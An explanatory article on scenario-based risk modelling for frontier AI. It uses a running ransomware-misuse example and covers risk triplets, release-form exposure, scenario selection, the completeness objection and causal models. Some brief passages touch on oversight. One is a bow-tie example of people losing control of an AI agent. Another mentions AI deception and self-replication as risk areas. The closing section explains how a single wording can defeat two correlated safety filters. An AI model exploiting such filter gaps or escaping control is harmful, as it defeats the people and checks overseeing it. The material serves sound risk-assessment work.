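# Scenario-based risk analysis for frontier AI systems

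## What a risk scenario is and what system-level means

Scenario-based risk analysis is a method for estimating how much harm a technology could do. Analysts describe specific sequences of events that lead to harm, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and compare the result with a level of risk that they or a regulator set beforehand. The method developed in the nuclear industry. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose engineers broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined these into an estimate for the whole accident. Researchers now apply the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and the European Union's Code of Practice calls for developers of these systems to model risk.

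Suppose a criminal group uses an AI system to extort small firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The system helps the group write messages that trick employees and adapt the ransomware to each firm.

### Risk as a list of triplets

How big a risk is that? Two risk consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the matter into three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. An analyst who answers them gets a list. Each row holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

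R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

In the ransomware case, the scenario in one row might be that the group locks a dental practice's files and the practice pays (*s*). The row would also contain the probability that this happens within a year (*p*) and the money the practice loses (*x*). Each row stands for a category of events. Kaplan and Garrick's example is "pipe break", which covers breaks of many sizes. They asked that the categories not overlap, so that nobody counts the same event twice.

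People often define risk as probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading and preferred "probability and consequence". For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 billion both multiply out to $100,000, but no sensible government would prepare for them in the same way. To show the difference, Kaplan and Garrick sorted scenarios from the smallest damage to the largest and added up the probabilities, starting with the largest. This produces a risk curve, which gives the chance of a loss at least as large as each size. The average of the curve is the expected harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses expected harm as its basic measure of AI misuse. It is convenient because analysts can add it up across scenarios, but it doesn't distinguish a rare disaster from frequent small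 losses with the same average.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study spotted another weakness early: the list contains only scenarios that somebody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this and proposed adding a row, number N+1, for "other" scenarios. The analyst has to give that row a probability too, and can always use the fact that no unlisted scenario has happened yet as evidence. That evidence carries some weight for reactors with a long operating record, but much less for AI systems, whose record is short and whose abilities change from one release to the next.

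### Hazard, harm, likelihood and severity

Kaplan and Garrick also separated risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in a liner. They wrote the relation as a symbolic fraction, hazard over safeguards, to show that more safeguards can make a risk as small as anyone likes but never zero. In a footnote, they formally defined hazard as the same list with the probabilities removed, leaving pairs of scenario and consequence.

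In the ransomware example, the hazard is the model's ability to write convincing messages and working malicious code, and the harm is the money the firms lose. Likelihood is how probable a successful extortion is, or how many the group can expect to carry out in a year. Severity is how much a firm loses each time. Safeguards can lower severity or likelihood without changing what the model can do. Good backups lower severity because a firm loses less when the group gets in, while the AI company can lower likelihood by closing the group's account.

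Likelihood needs a careful definition because nobody has decades of data on AI-assisted crime. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. To give belief a scale, they imagined drawing from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident that it will happen as they are of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. On this view, an analyst can state a probability for something that has never happened, and a shortage of data is a reason to use probabilities because there is nothing else to use.

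ISO/IEC Guide 51, which underlies many product-safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), adopts that wording for frontier AI. ISO 31000, a broader standard, defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give priority to the narrower definition because they are concerned with harm to people.

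*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk scenario as a logically ordered chain of events from a single hazard to a concrete harm. According to the paper, a well-formed scenario should name the hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events, the barriers that may stop them, and the final harm. A statement such as "Criminals could misuse AI" leaves out nearly all of these elements.

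### Why a capability is not yet a risk

AI companies mostly measure capabilities, such as whether a model can find a flaw in software or plan a long task. Touzet and colleagues call these "sources of risks, not risks themselves", and Jackson and colleagues agree. Whether a capability leads to harm also depends on people and defences. In a cyberattack for profit, for example, someone has to want the money, get access to the model, choose a victim, get past the victim's security and collect the payment. A test score covers at most one or two of these conditions.

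Anterola and colleagues modelled the extra cybercrime that a frontier model would cause if anyone could use it, based partly on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Tripling the success rate raised the modelled harm by only about a fifth, from about $55.9 billion a year to $67.9 billion. Most of the total came from high-volume crime such as phishing, payment fraud and ransomware against smaller firms, which the researchers estimated without using the test. They chose the inputs themselves and describe them as unverified, so the dollar amounts are weak evidence of actual harm, but the calculation does show how loosely a capability score and an estimate of harm can be related.

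### The model and the system around it

A model is a trained network, stored as a large file of numbers called weights. People only use it as part of a system, which also includes an interface, tools, the software that feeds the model instructions and carries out its replies (developers call this scaffolding), and any safeguards the company has added. Jackson and colleagues therefore assess systems. A system-level analysis also covers the users and the surroundings, because the same weights can carry very different risks depending on how people access them.

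If the ransomware group uses a chat service, its members must open an account, ask for help, copy out the answers and do every step of the crime themselves. The company running the service can refuse requests, keep logs and ban the account, and the number of victims depends on how many hours the criminals work.

A model acting as an agent, with tools and network access, can carry out steps that a person used to do, and many copies can work at once. Anterola and colleagues warn that the volume of attacks may then depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many criminals there are, which would make their own estimates too low. The computing budget also matters. They cite tests by Folkerts and colleagues (2026) in which, with the same model weights, performance on the simulated network attack rose by up to 59% when the models could process 100 million tokens (fragments of text) instead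 of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off.

The scenario changes again if the group can download the model's weights. The group can then run the model on its own machines, where the company can't monitor its use or shut it off, and can train the model not to refuse requests. If the company later discovers a danger, it can't recall the copies.

Anterola and colleagues assigned exposure values to several forms of release for a model at the level of Mythos Preview. Their reference was public access through an API (an interface that lets customers' programs send requests to a model on the company's servers), which they set at 1.

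| Form of release | Exposure relative to public API | Modelled extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2.00 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1.00 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | close to 0 | under $0.01 billion |

These too are the authors' assumptions, scaled to an estimate of $500 billion for worldwide cybercrime damage per year that could be five times too high or two times too low. They also leave out any benefit to defenders who use the same model. The build of the exposure figure is more instructive than its value:

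s = A × C × T × D + L

Here A is the share of attackers who get access, C is how much of the model's capability they can still use, T is how fast they can work, D is how often monitoring misses them, and L is what leaks out by other routes, such as theft. Vetting customers mainly lowers A, by an amount that depends on the attacker. Low-skilled criminals rarely pass an identity check, but a state's agents can pose as a legitimate business, so the values in the row for vetted customers vary by almost a factor of 100. Any estimate of a safeguard's effect therefore needs to specify the attacker.

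The boundaries of an AI system are often unclear. One company may train a model, another adapt it, and a third build it into a product connected to customers' data. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list these dependencies or to divide responsibility for them, and they expect blind spots where one company's work meets another's. An analyst who studies a chat service learns little about an agent that someone else builds on the same model.

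### Capability thresholds and the complaint against them

AI companies usually still start from the model. A company names a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers safeguards or a halt, and ties an if-then rule to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example that if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer tightens security, restricts deployment and monitors use in real time. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI developers promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. By December 2025, the evaluation organisation METR had found capability thresholds in 9 of 12 published company policies, according to a count cited by Anterola and colleagues.

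Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" level for cyber capability if, for instance, it can automate entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In April 2026 the company placed GPT-5.5 at that level, added safeguards and opened a restricted-access programme, which is how the policy was meant to work.

Such rules let a company test a model before release without forecasting what criminals will do, and outsiders can repeat the test. Although Anterola and colleagues are interested in expected harm, they also propose a threshold like this, with extra safeguards required as soon as a model's rate of completing the 32-step attack is distinguishable from zero. They reason that people will argue much more about whether the threshold should be 5% or 10% than about whether a model has ever completed the attack.

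Researchers turned to scenario analysis because if-then rules don't estimate how much harm will still occur after a safeguard is triggered. If a model crosses a capability threshold and the company adds monitoring, the rule doesn't show how many small firms the ransomware group will still hit next year, or whether the monitoring prevents half of those attacks or one in a hundred. Jackson and colleagues conclude that capability tests show neither a system's absolute risk nor whether its safeguards match the threat. Ziosi and colleagues add that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when they aren't tied to a specific sequence of events leading to harm.

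A policy can name a large harm without saying how likely it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a company that defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability for it. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the company supplied *x* but not *p*. Policies often leave out access as well. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out what a developer must do as capability rises but include little about who may obtain that capability. The table above suggests that who has access can matter a great deal.

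Analysts use scenario analysis to try to supply the missing quantities in five stages. First, they write down how the ransomware group gets from the AI system to a paid ransom. Second, they model this story as a series of linked steps whose probabilities they can estimate. Third, they score the scenario twice, first for a baseline in which the group has no useful AI and then for the case in which it does, and the difference shows what the system adds. Jackson and colleagues and Anterola and colleagues both describe a six-step method by Murray and colleagues (2025) that covers these three stages, with four of the steps devoted to scoring. Fourth, the analysts compare the result with a risk threshold, which is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Finally, someone with the authority to decide chooses whether to release the system, restrict it or hold it back. If the company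 adds a safeguard instead, the analysts change the step it affects and score the scenario again.

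## How scenarios are written and chosen

A scenario has to be specific enough that two analysts who estimate its likelihood are estimating the same thing. The sentence "Criminals could use AI to attack businesses and do serious damage" is too vague for this. One analyst may picture a teenager sending scam emails and call it certain, while another may picture a gang shutting down a chain of hospitals and call it rare. Neither is wrong, but their estimates can't be usefully compared because they are for different events. The table shows that sentence beside a fictional version of the ransomware example that an analyst could score.

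| Part | Vague version | Version an analyst can score |
|---|---|---|
| Actor or initiating event | "Criminals" | A group of about ten people who want money and can run existing ransomware but can't write their own |
| AI system and access | "AI" | A frontier model behind a paid chat account, with no tools and no network access |
| Target | "Businesses" | Firms with fewer than 50 employees in one country |
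| Steps | "Attack" | The group picks a firm, gets into its network by deceiving an employee, locks its files, demands money and collects it |
| Safeguards in place | None | The AI company refuses openly criminal requests and bans the accounts it catches; about half the firms keep backups out of the group's reach |
| Harm and its unit | "Serious damage" | Money the firms lose to ransoms, lost trade and repairs, in US dollars |
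| Time period | None | The 12 months after the model's release |

A change in any row can change the estimate. For an accident, the first row describes an initiating event instead of an actor. For example, a company might give an AI agent permission to make payments when the agent should only prepare them.

Published checklists tend to be shorter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, advises companies to specify the threat actor, the vulnerabilities, the attack techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. The list omits the time period, so an estimate of ten victims could refer to a week or a decade. It also omits existing safeguards, although the Forum suggests using finished scenarios to test them.

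*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by the research organisation SaferAI, presents nine scenarios and measures harm per year. It assumes that attackers have complete access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, either because they got around a company's safeguards or because they modified a model with open weights. Its ransomware estimate therefore applies when the AI company's refusals and monitoring don't work at all. Estimating how much those safeguards reduce harm would require changing this assumption and scoring the scenario again.

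### Four ways of generating scenarios

An analyst can reason forwards from a cause to its possible harms, or backwards from a harm to its causes. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and recommends both directions. For backward reasoning it suggests the fishbone method, in which people trace a risk back to its sources on a diagram by repeatedly asking "how might that occur?" It recommends taxonomies even more strongly, because sorting known risks into categories can reveal others. Researchers have since developed more specific procedures for AI.

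SaferAI's procedure combines an actor, a target and a vector, which means a type of attack. For actors, Murray and colleagues borrow a five-level scale from RAND, a research institute. It runs from OC1, amateur attempts by hobbyists, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. For targets, they start from American and British government lists of critical sectors and sort these into four groups:

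- organisations with money or valuable data, such as banks and hospitals
- targets of espionage, such as defence firms
- infrastructure that depends on industrial control systems, such as power and water
- transport and emergency services

For vectors, they began with seven types of attack from Rodriguez and colleagues' (2025) study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Some, such as phishing, are only one step of an attack, so the researchers worked with security experts to define complete attacks. They didn't treat the attacker's intent or the target's defences as separate dimensions, since the other choices largely determine both.

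In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues start with the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances, meaning the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act. They then add the impact domains where harm occurs: individuals, society and the biosphere. Their taxonomy narrows in five levels from these broad categories to individual hazards, and assessors add their own hazards at the lower levels.

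The assessors then do several exercises. In bottleneck analysis, they imagine raising one feature to the highest level plausible for the system while holding the others fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. For the ransomware group's chat service, they might raise the model's knowledge of psychology but not its coding ability, and find that the group could deceive far more employees with the same malware. In another exercise, they consider what happens when the system does a harmful task well or a useful task badly. They also check for features that become more dangerous in combination.

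Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies a framework the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation. The analyst names a deployment environment, a threat source and an enabling capability. In the running example, these could be a public chat service, the criminal group, and skill at writing convincing messages. Together they form a concrete threat scenario, which the framework treats as a "yellow line", or early warning. The unacceptable outcome it could contribute to is a "red line". The laboratory used this analysis for seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks, deception by AI models and self-replication.

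The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to begin with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. Companies can find these by studying precedents, such as the Morris worm of 1988 and the NotPetya attack of 2017, by surveying experts, and by holding workshops for AI researchers and security specialists. They then work out how an attacker could cause these outcomes and look for bottlenecks, the steps at which the attacker would struggle without AI. The Forum also wants companies to write down their assumptions about the attacker's tools, skills and resources.

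These procedures differ most when nobody intends the harm. Suppose an AI agent misreads an instruction and cancels a hospital's medicine orders. SaferAI's combinations would never produce this case because they all include an attacker, and the Forum's threat modelling is about deliberate misuse. Wisakanto and colleagues' question about useful tasks done badly would prompt an analyst to consider it. Shanghai AI Lab's format can also describe it if the analyst may name the model itself as the threat source, which seems necessary for an area like self-replication.

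Wisakanto and colleagues accept less precision in return for wider coverage. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) call this choice of scenarios systematic "but potentially overwhelming" in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which sets out SaferAI's general method. An advantage of SaferAI's combinations is that another team could rebuild them from the same published lists, whereas workshop scenarios depend on who attends.

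### From 560 combinations to nine

Five levels of actor, four groups of target and seven types of attack make 140 combinations. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues start from individual sectors and count 560. That is too many to model in detail, so the researchers applied four filters.

They favoured attacks that historical data show to be common, such as ransomware against companies. They removed unrealistic combinations, for instance hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably, by making attacks more successful, more numerous or able to reach better-defended targets. Finally, they dropped scenarios that were very similar to others. Four cybersecurity experts helped them revise the list several times, and Murray and colleagues ended up with these nine:

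| No. | Attacker level | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 | Organisations with money or data | Phishing and email fraud |
| 2 | OC2 | Organisations with money or data | Data theft and extortion with purchased passwords |
| 3 | OC2 | Organisations with money or data | Phishing and software that steals passwords |
| 4 | OC3 | Organisations with money or data | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
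| 5 | OC3 | Small firms | Ransomware |
| 6 | OC3 | Large firms | Ransomware |
| 7 | OC4 | Small infrastructure facilities | Sabotage |
| 8 | OC4 | Large infrastructure facilities | Sabotage |
| 9 | OC5 | Defence, government and communications | Espionage |

Scenario 5 resembles the running example, except that the attackers get in through software exposed to the internet and also threaten to publish what they steal. The researchers paired scenario 5 with 6, and 7 with 8, to see whether AI lets the same attackers move up to larger and better-defended targets.

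### What precedent and realism can leave out

Analysts have good reason to prefer scenarios based on common attacks, because they can look up how often these attacks happen and what they cost, and experts who have dealt with them can correct a bad estimate. But AI may matter most for attacks that hardly anyone has tried because they took too much work. For example, a ransomware group might use AI to study every employee of 10,000 small firms before writing to any of them. No gang has had the staff for that, so historical data would give little reason to include the scenario.

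SaferAI's researchers know about this problem. In the method paper, they add novelty as a criterion and ask which scenarios were impossible before. Their example is an attacker who uses AI to overwhelm defences that used to be sufficient, simply by attacking faster and more widely. But the four filters in the cyber report don't include novelty.

The realism filter has a similar weakness. Hobbyists with little help generally can't attack a power station today, but the exercise is meant to find out what help from AI would change. None of the nine scenarios sets a low-skilled attacker against a well-defended target, and the two pairs vary the target but keep the attacker the same. Yet according to the Frontier Model Forum, almost all of its members' cyber thresholds focus on how far AI can make up for an attacker's lack of expertise.

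SaferAI's models can partly account for this effect, because each includes an estimate of the number of attackers, which experts can raise if they think AI will bring in people who previously lacked the skill. The models then treat these newcomers as more gangs of an existing type, with the same targets and methods. That may be reasonable for ransomware, where most attackers want money, but it is less so for a hobbyist who wants to cause a blackout.

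If researchers choose scenarios by expected uplift and underestimate it for one, they may drop that scenario, never score it, and never discover the mistake. They can discover an overestimate because the scenario stays on the list. When the researchers scored the nine scenarios, two showed no added risk from the AI systems of the time, so the expected uplift had been too high for those systems.

None of the nine scenarios in the table involves transport or emergency services, though these form one of the four groups of targets. Murray and colleagues measure all harm in dollars for simplicity, but acknowledge that cyberattacks can injure or kill people. If ransomware delays operations at a hospital, the patients' injuries count only as a dollar cost. The method paper does not claim to cover diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

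### The completeness objection

Suppose all the scenarios on a list add up to very little harm. Critics say that this doesn't show the system to be safe, because the list may have left something out. If no two scenarios overlap, the total risk has two parts:

R(total) = R(listed) + R(unlisted)

The argument's first premise is that harm can't be negative, so total harm is at least as large as the harm from unlisted scenarios. The second is that a list of scenarios can't be used to prove that it is complete, so it puts no upper limit on the harm from unlisted scenarios. If both premises hold, total harm could be very high even when the figure for the listed scenarios is low.

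Scenario analysis is better at showing that a system is too dangerous than at showing that it is safe enough, because analysts may leave out scenarios that would add to the expected harm. Suppose a regulator allows expected harm of $1 billion a year, and the estimates for the listed scenarios are sound. If those scenarios add up to $1.2 billion, the system is over the limit regardless of what was left out. If they add up to $300 million, the system is within the limit only if the missing scenarios add no more than $700 million, which can't be estimated from the list.

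The harm that people do with a system can't be negative, but marginal risk, the change from a baseline, can be. If AI helps small firms repair a weakness before the ransomware group finds it, an analyst who leaves out that case overestimates the total. Critics can avoid this problem by considering only gross harm, but then their argument doesn't show whether releasing the system makes things worse overall.

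The premise about completeness is harder to avoid. An analyst could make every possible attack fit by adding "other" to the lists of actors, targets and attacks, but nobody could estimate how often an unspecified actor will attack an unspecified target in an unspecified way. Evidence that doesn't depend on the lists is more useful. Murray and colleagues mention that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk of such attacks. This bound covers every route to an attack, including those nobody has described, but it comes from years when attackers had weaker AI.

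Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a harsher version of the objection in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series in which authors speak for themselves and not for the whole institute. They reviewed five AI companies' safety policies, dated December 2023 to March 2025, and compared the companies to people crossing a minefield who plan only for the mines they can detect.

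In their view, the risks that people can describe are "neither complete nor a representative sample" of all risks. A pollster can estimate a country's opinion from a thousand people because they are chosen at random, whereas people come up with the scenarios that are easy to imagine. Collman and colleagues add that a model's abilities tend to rise together. A model that crosses a threshold on a company's list may also have crossed unlisted ones, which the safeguards for the listed ability may not address.

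They also warn that when something is searching hard for a weakness, a defence that covers 99% of the possible attacks can succeed only 1% of the time. This extreme case requires an opponent who nearly always finds the gap. A ransomware group that wants easy money may move on to another firm. But even that group will try a new method if the old ones stop working, so the risk from unlisted methods can grow as safeguards reduce the risk from listed ones.

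Collman and colleagues' best example comes from Anthropic's March 2025 policy. The company committed to making a compelling case that none of the threats it hadn't evaluated posed a substantial risk. But it left highly persuasive AI out of the policy's commitments, saying it didn't yet understand this ability well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that a company may set a risk aside if it has shown the risk to be small, but not merely because the risk is hard to understand.

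They still want each company to estimate the total risk, including risk from unknown pathways, "even if that number is itself a guess", and to state how much remaining risk it accepts. They expect an honest figure would be too high to justify continuing. But their objection doesn't depend on that belief, and it applies to SaferAI's nine scenarios as much as to a company's list of dangerous abilities.

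### How far the replies go

An incomplete list of scenarios may still be useful if the scenarios are representative. Murray and colleagues say that scenarios used to decide whether to release a model must represent a sufficiently large part of the possible risks. Nobody has measured what share of the harm such a list covers, but if analysts knew it, they could divide the listed total by that share to estimate the overall harm. A listed total of $300 million would mean about $333 million overall if the list covered 90% of the harm, and $1 billion if it covered 30%.

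SaferAI's filters also favour common attacks and those in which AI is expected to help the attacker, so the selected scenarios aren't meant to be a typical sample. This is sensible for deciding where to put safeguards. If a few kinds of attack cause most of the damage, the selected scenarios may account for most of the total, but not if a single rare disaster outweighs everything on the list. The method paper describes the approach at one point as "designed to exhaustively map out all possible risk scenarios", but elsewhere it says, more defensibly, that not all scenarios can or need to be modelled.

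Another reply is to add an allowance for missing scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, and they recommend an "ample buffer" for unknown risks. Joe Rogero is an author of both this paper and the MIRI essay that makes the critique. Kaplan and Garrick's extra row for "other" scenarios serves the same purpose as the buffer.

The size of the allowance is hard to choose. Suppose unlisted disasters happen independently, at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance of seeing none in T years is then e^(−λT). This falls below 5% when λ is larger than about 3/T, so T years without an unlisted disaster is evidence that the rate is below 3/T. If a reactor design has run for a combined 3,000 years without an unlisted accident, the rate is probably below one per 1,000 years of operation. If an AI model has been available for one year without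 an unlisted disaster, the same calculation gives a limit of three disasters a year, which is too high to be reassuring.

Analysts have to set the allowance for unlisted scenarios largely by judgement. Writing it down is still an improvement, because those scenarios would otherwise count as zero, and outsiders can challenge a number they can see. But if the allowance is larger than the total for all the listed scenarios, the decision to release the system will depend mostly on a guess.

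Companies can also keep revising the list. The Frontier Model Forum tells them to update their threat models with new incident reports, security research and test results. Collman and colleagues point to the petroleum industry, where investigators of accidents and near misses have procedures for documenting previously unknown risks. Revision works well when small harms come before large ones. If a handful of firms report a new kind of AI-assisted extortion, analysts can add it before it reaches thousands.

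It works badly when the first case is already a disaster, or when nobody can reverse the release, as with downloadable weights. Collman and colleagues similarly criticize OpenAI's December 2023 policy, which promised to identify and track unknown categories of catastrophic risk "as they emerge". They argue that protection has to be in place before the risks emerge.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose searching deliberately for scenarios that no one has imagined yet. They divide events into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". In their proposal, an agency writes a detailed story about a catastrophe, which moves an event from the third group to the second. Insurance underwriters then estimate the catastrophe's probability and the losses it would cause. The agency combines these figures with estimates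 for events that have already happened, publishes the result and writes another story.

The underwriters take no part in writing the stories. Carpenter and colleagues think this separation matters because people who invent a vivid catastrophe may come to believe in it too readily, while an underwriter can judge it with detachment and assign it a low probability. They hope the process will reduce both exaggerated fears and complacency, which they call "the Lucretius problem", Nassim Taleb's term for assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

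They also calculate what an analyst loses by not speculating:

β = (π − 1) × λ × ξ

Here λ is how often the imagined event would happen per year, ξ is the average loss, and π is the chance that the analyst would have thought of it anyway. For an event that happens once in 50 years and costs $10 billion, the expected loss is $200 million a year. If π is one quarter, β is −$150 million, so on average the analyst's estimate is $150 million too low. But the formula measures this error against the underwriters' own figures for λ and ξ, which could also be wrong.

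Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is no "reality check" on losses from an event that hasn't happened. They model the underwriters' errors as random, with an average of zero. If all the underwriters shared a mistaken belief about AI, their errors would be in the same direction and wouldn't cancel out.

Carpenter and colleagues model the process on an exercise under the US government's terrorism insurance programme. Insurers estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive material at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. Nothing of the kind has ever happened, so the exercise shows that insurers can estimate losses without a precedent. However, it mainly covers losses, and AI risk analysis also needs probabilities. The exact details help with losses because insurers can check which nearby buildings and workers they cover. But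 those details make the probability almost meaningless, since the chance of a bomb at that corner at that hour is close to zero. Someone would have to decide what wider class of attacks the scenario represents, and Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details matter for that. Insurers also report only their own losses, so the total would omit harm that no policy covers.

However many stories the agency writes, its estimate never includes events that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues say this is no argument against speculation, because an analyst who doesn't speculate would miss those events too. They warn in a footnote that people who speculate for a living may become overconfident and underestimate the remaining risk, while someone who has never speculated might assume it is very large.

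## How a written scenario becomes a causal model

A causal model splits the ransomware scenario into linked steps, so that experts can estimate each step separately and critics can say which estimate they reject. An expert asked how likely the whole scenario is would have to judge the employee's caution, the firm's defences and its willingness to pay all at once, and nobody could tell which of these judgements produced the answer. Techniques for building causal models differ in their starting point and their output.

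### Event trees and the product rule

To build an event tree, the analyst starts with one initiating event and lists, in order, the events that may or may not follow. Each of these events splits the path in two. The result is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

In the ransomware example, the initiating event is the group's message to a small firm. The four steps that follow are deception, access, locking and payment, with chances of success p₁ to p₄. An attempt can end in five ways, because it can fail at any of the four steps or succeed at all of them.

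| How the attempt ends | Harm to the firm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No employee believes the message | None | 1 − p₁ |
| The group deceives an employee but doesn't get into the network | Little or none | p₁(1 − p₂) |
| The group gets in but can't lock the files | Cost of investigating | p₁p₂(1 − p₃) |
| The group locks the files but the firm refuses to pay | Lost trade and repairs | p₁p₂p₃(1 − p₄) |
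| The firm pays | Ransom, lost trade and repairs | p₁p₂p₃p₄ |

The five probabilities add up to 1. The last one follows the product rule, which gives the probability that a scenario *s* runs to its end:

P(s) = ∏ P(step i | earlier steps)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together", and the vertical bar means "given". So p₂ is the chance of getting into the network of a firm where an employee has just believed the message. Such a firm may well have weaker defences than most.

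The product of the steps' probabilities shrinks as the number of steps grows. Four steps that each succeed 90% of the time give an overall probability of 66%, but fourteen give only 23%. An analyst who divides a scenario into many small steps can therefore get a low figure just because the experts hesitated to say "almost certain" about steps that nearly always work.

In their method paper for SaferAI, Murray and colleagues split a step until an expert can estimate it. They stop when a finer division would force them to choose between specific methods and so leave some out. For example, an expert may have a good idea of how often a state's hackers get into a certain kind of network without being able to list every way in. They also leave out steps that help the attacker but aren't required, and steps whose failure they have already counted elsewhere.

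### Fault trees, AND and OR

A fault tree works backward from one harm, called the top event, to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Suppose the top event is that a firm pays a ransom because it has no other way to recover its files. For this to happen, attackers must get into the firm's systems AND lock its files, AND the firm must lack a usable backup. The attackers can get in by deceiving an employee OR by using a stolen password.

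When the causes are independent, the rules are:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

The OR rule gives the chance that at least one route works, which is 1 minus the chance that neither does. If two independent routes work 30% and 20% of the time, both work in 6% of cases and at least one works in 44%. Adding the two figures would give 50%, which counts the 6% overlap twice.

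In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues add a rule called CHOICE for cases where either route would work but the attacker can try only one, for instance because a failed first attempt might alert the victim. With the same two routes, the attacker's chance of success is then at most 30%, so an analyst who used OR by mistake would overestimate it by almost half.

A fault tree also yields minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the harm. The two sets here both include locked files and no backup. The third cause is a deceived employee in one set and a stolen password in the other. Training employees to spot false messages guards against only the first set, while a good backup guards against both. Touzet and colleagues recommend using these sets to decide which paths to quantify and guard first. Engineers often combine the two kinds of tree, using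 an event tree for the order of events and a fault tree for how each safeguard could fail.

An OR rule normally has a "leak" term for causes that nobody listed. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they haven't included every path to success. The model of a single scenario can therefore be incomplete, just as the list of scenarios can.

### Bow-ties and Bayesian networks

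A bow-tie diagram has a critical event in the middle, a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. The analyst marks safeguards on the lines connecting causes, event and consequences. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the critical event is that people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. Limits on computing power, which might prevent the loss, are on the left, and an internationally coordinated shutdown, which might contain the damage, is on the right.

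For the ransomware group, the critical event could be gaining access to the firm's network. The AI company's refusals and account bans would then lie on the path through deceptive messages, but not on the path through stolen passwords. The diagram makes a path without safeguards easy to spot, but doesn't by itself give a probability. Koessler and Schuett recommend bow-ties to AI companies because they are simple and focus on safeguards, though they also consider the simplicity a major limitation.

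A Bayesian network can represent causes that several steps share. The analyst draws the variables, adds arrows to show which ones influence which, and states how probable each variable's values are for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The analyst can then calculate the probability of any outcome and update it with new evidence.

Suppose one variable is how careful the firm is about security, with arrows to access, locking and payment. If the analyst learns that the group got in, the firm is more likely to be careless, and so more likely to have no backup. An event tree that uses the average firm for every step would leave out this link.

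Murray and colleagues found that fault and event trees alone are easy to follow but handle shared causes, feedback and uncertain inputs poorly. They therefore place fragments of both kinds of tree inside a Bayesian network.

### When safeguards fail together

Suppose a chat service has one filter that checks requests and another that checks replies, and each misses one harmful case in 100. If the filters fail independently, both miss the same case once in 10,000:

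1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

Now suppose that the second filter fails in a tenth of the cases where the first has failed:

1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

Ten times as many harmful cases get through, but each filter still misses one in 100 overall, so a company that tests the filters separately would get the same results in both situations.

The common cause can be very rare. If one harmful request in 1,100 uses a wording that always gets past both filters, and on other requests the filters fail independently, each slightly less than once in 100, both filters will fail together on about one harmful request in 1,000, which matches the one-in-1,000 figure. But a criminal who discovers the wording will use it every time, and neither filter will stop those requests.

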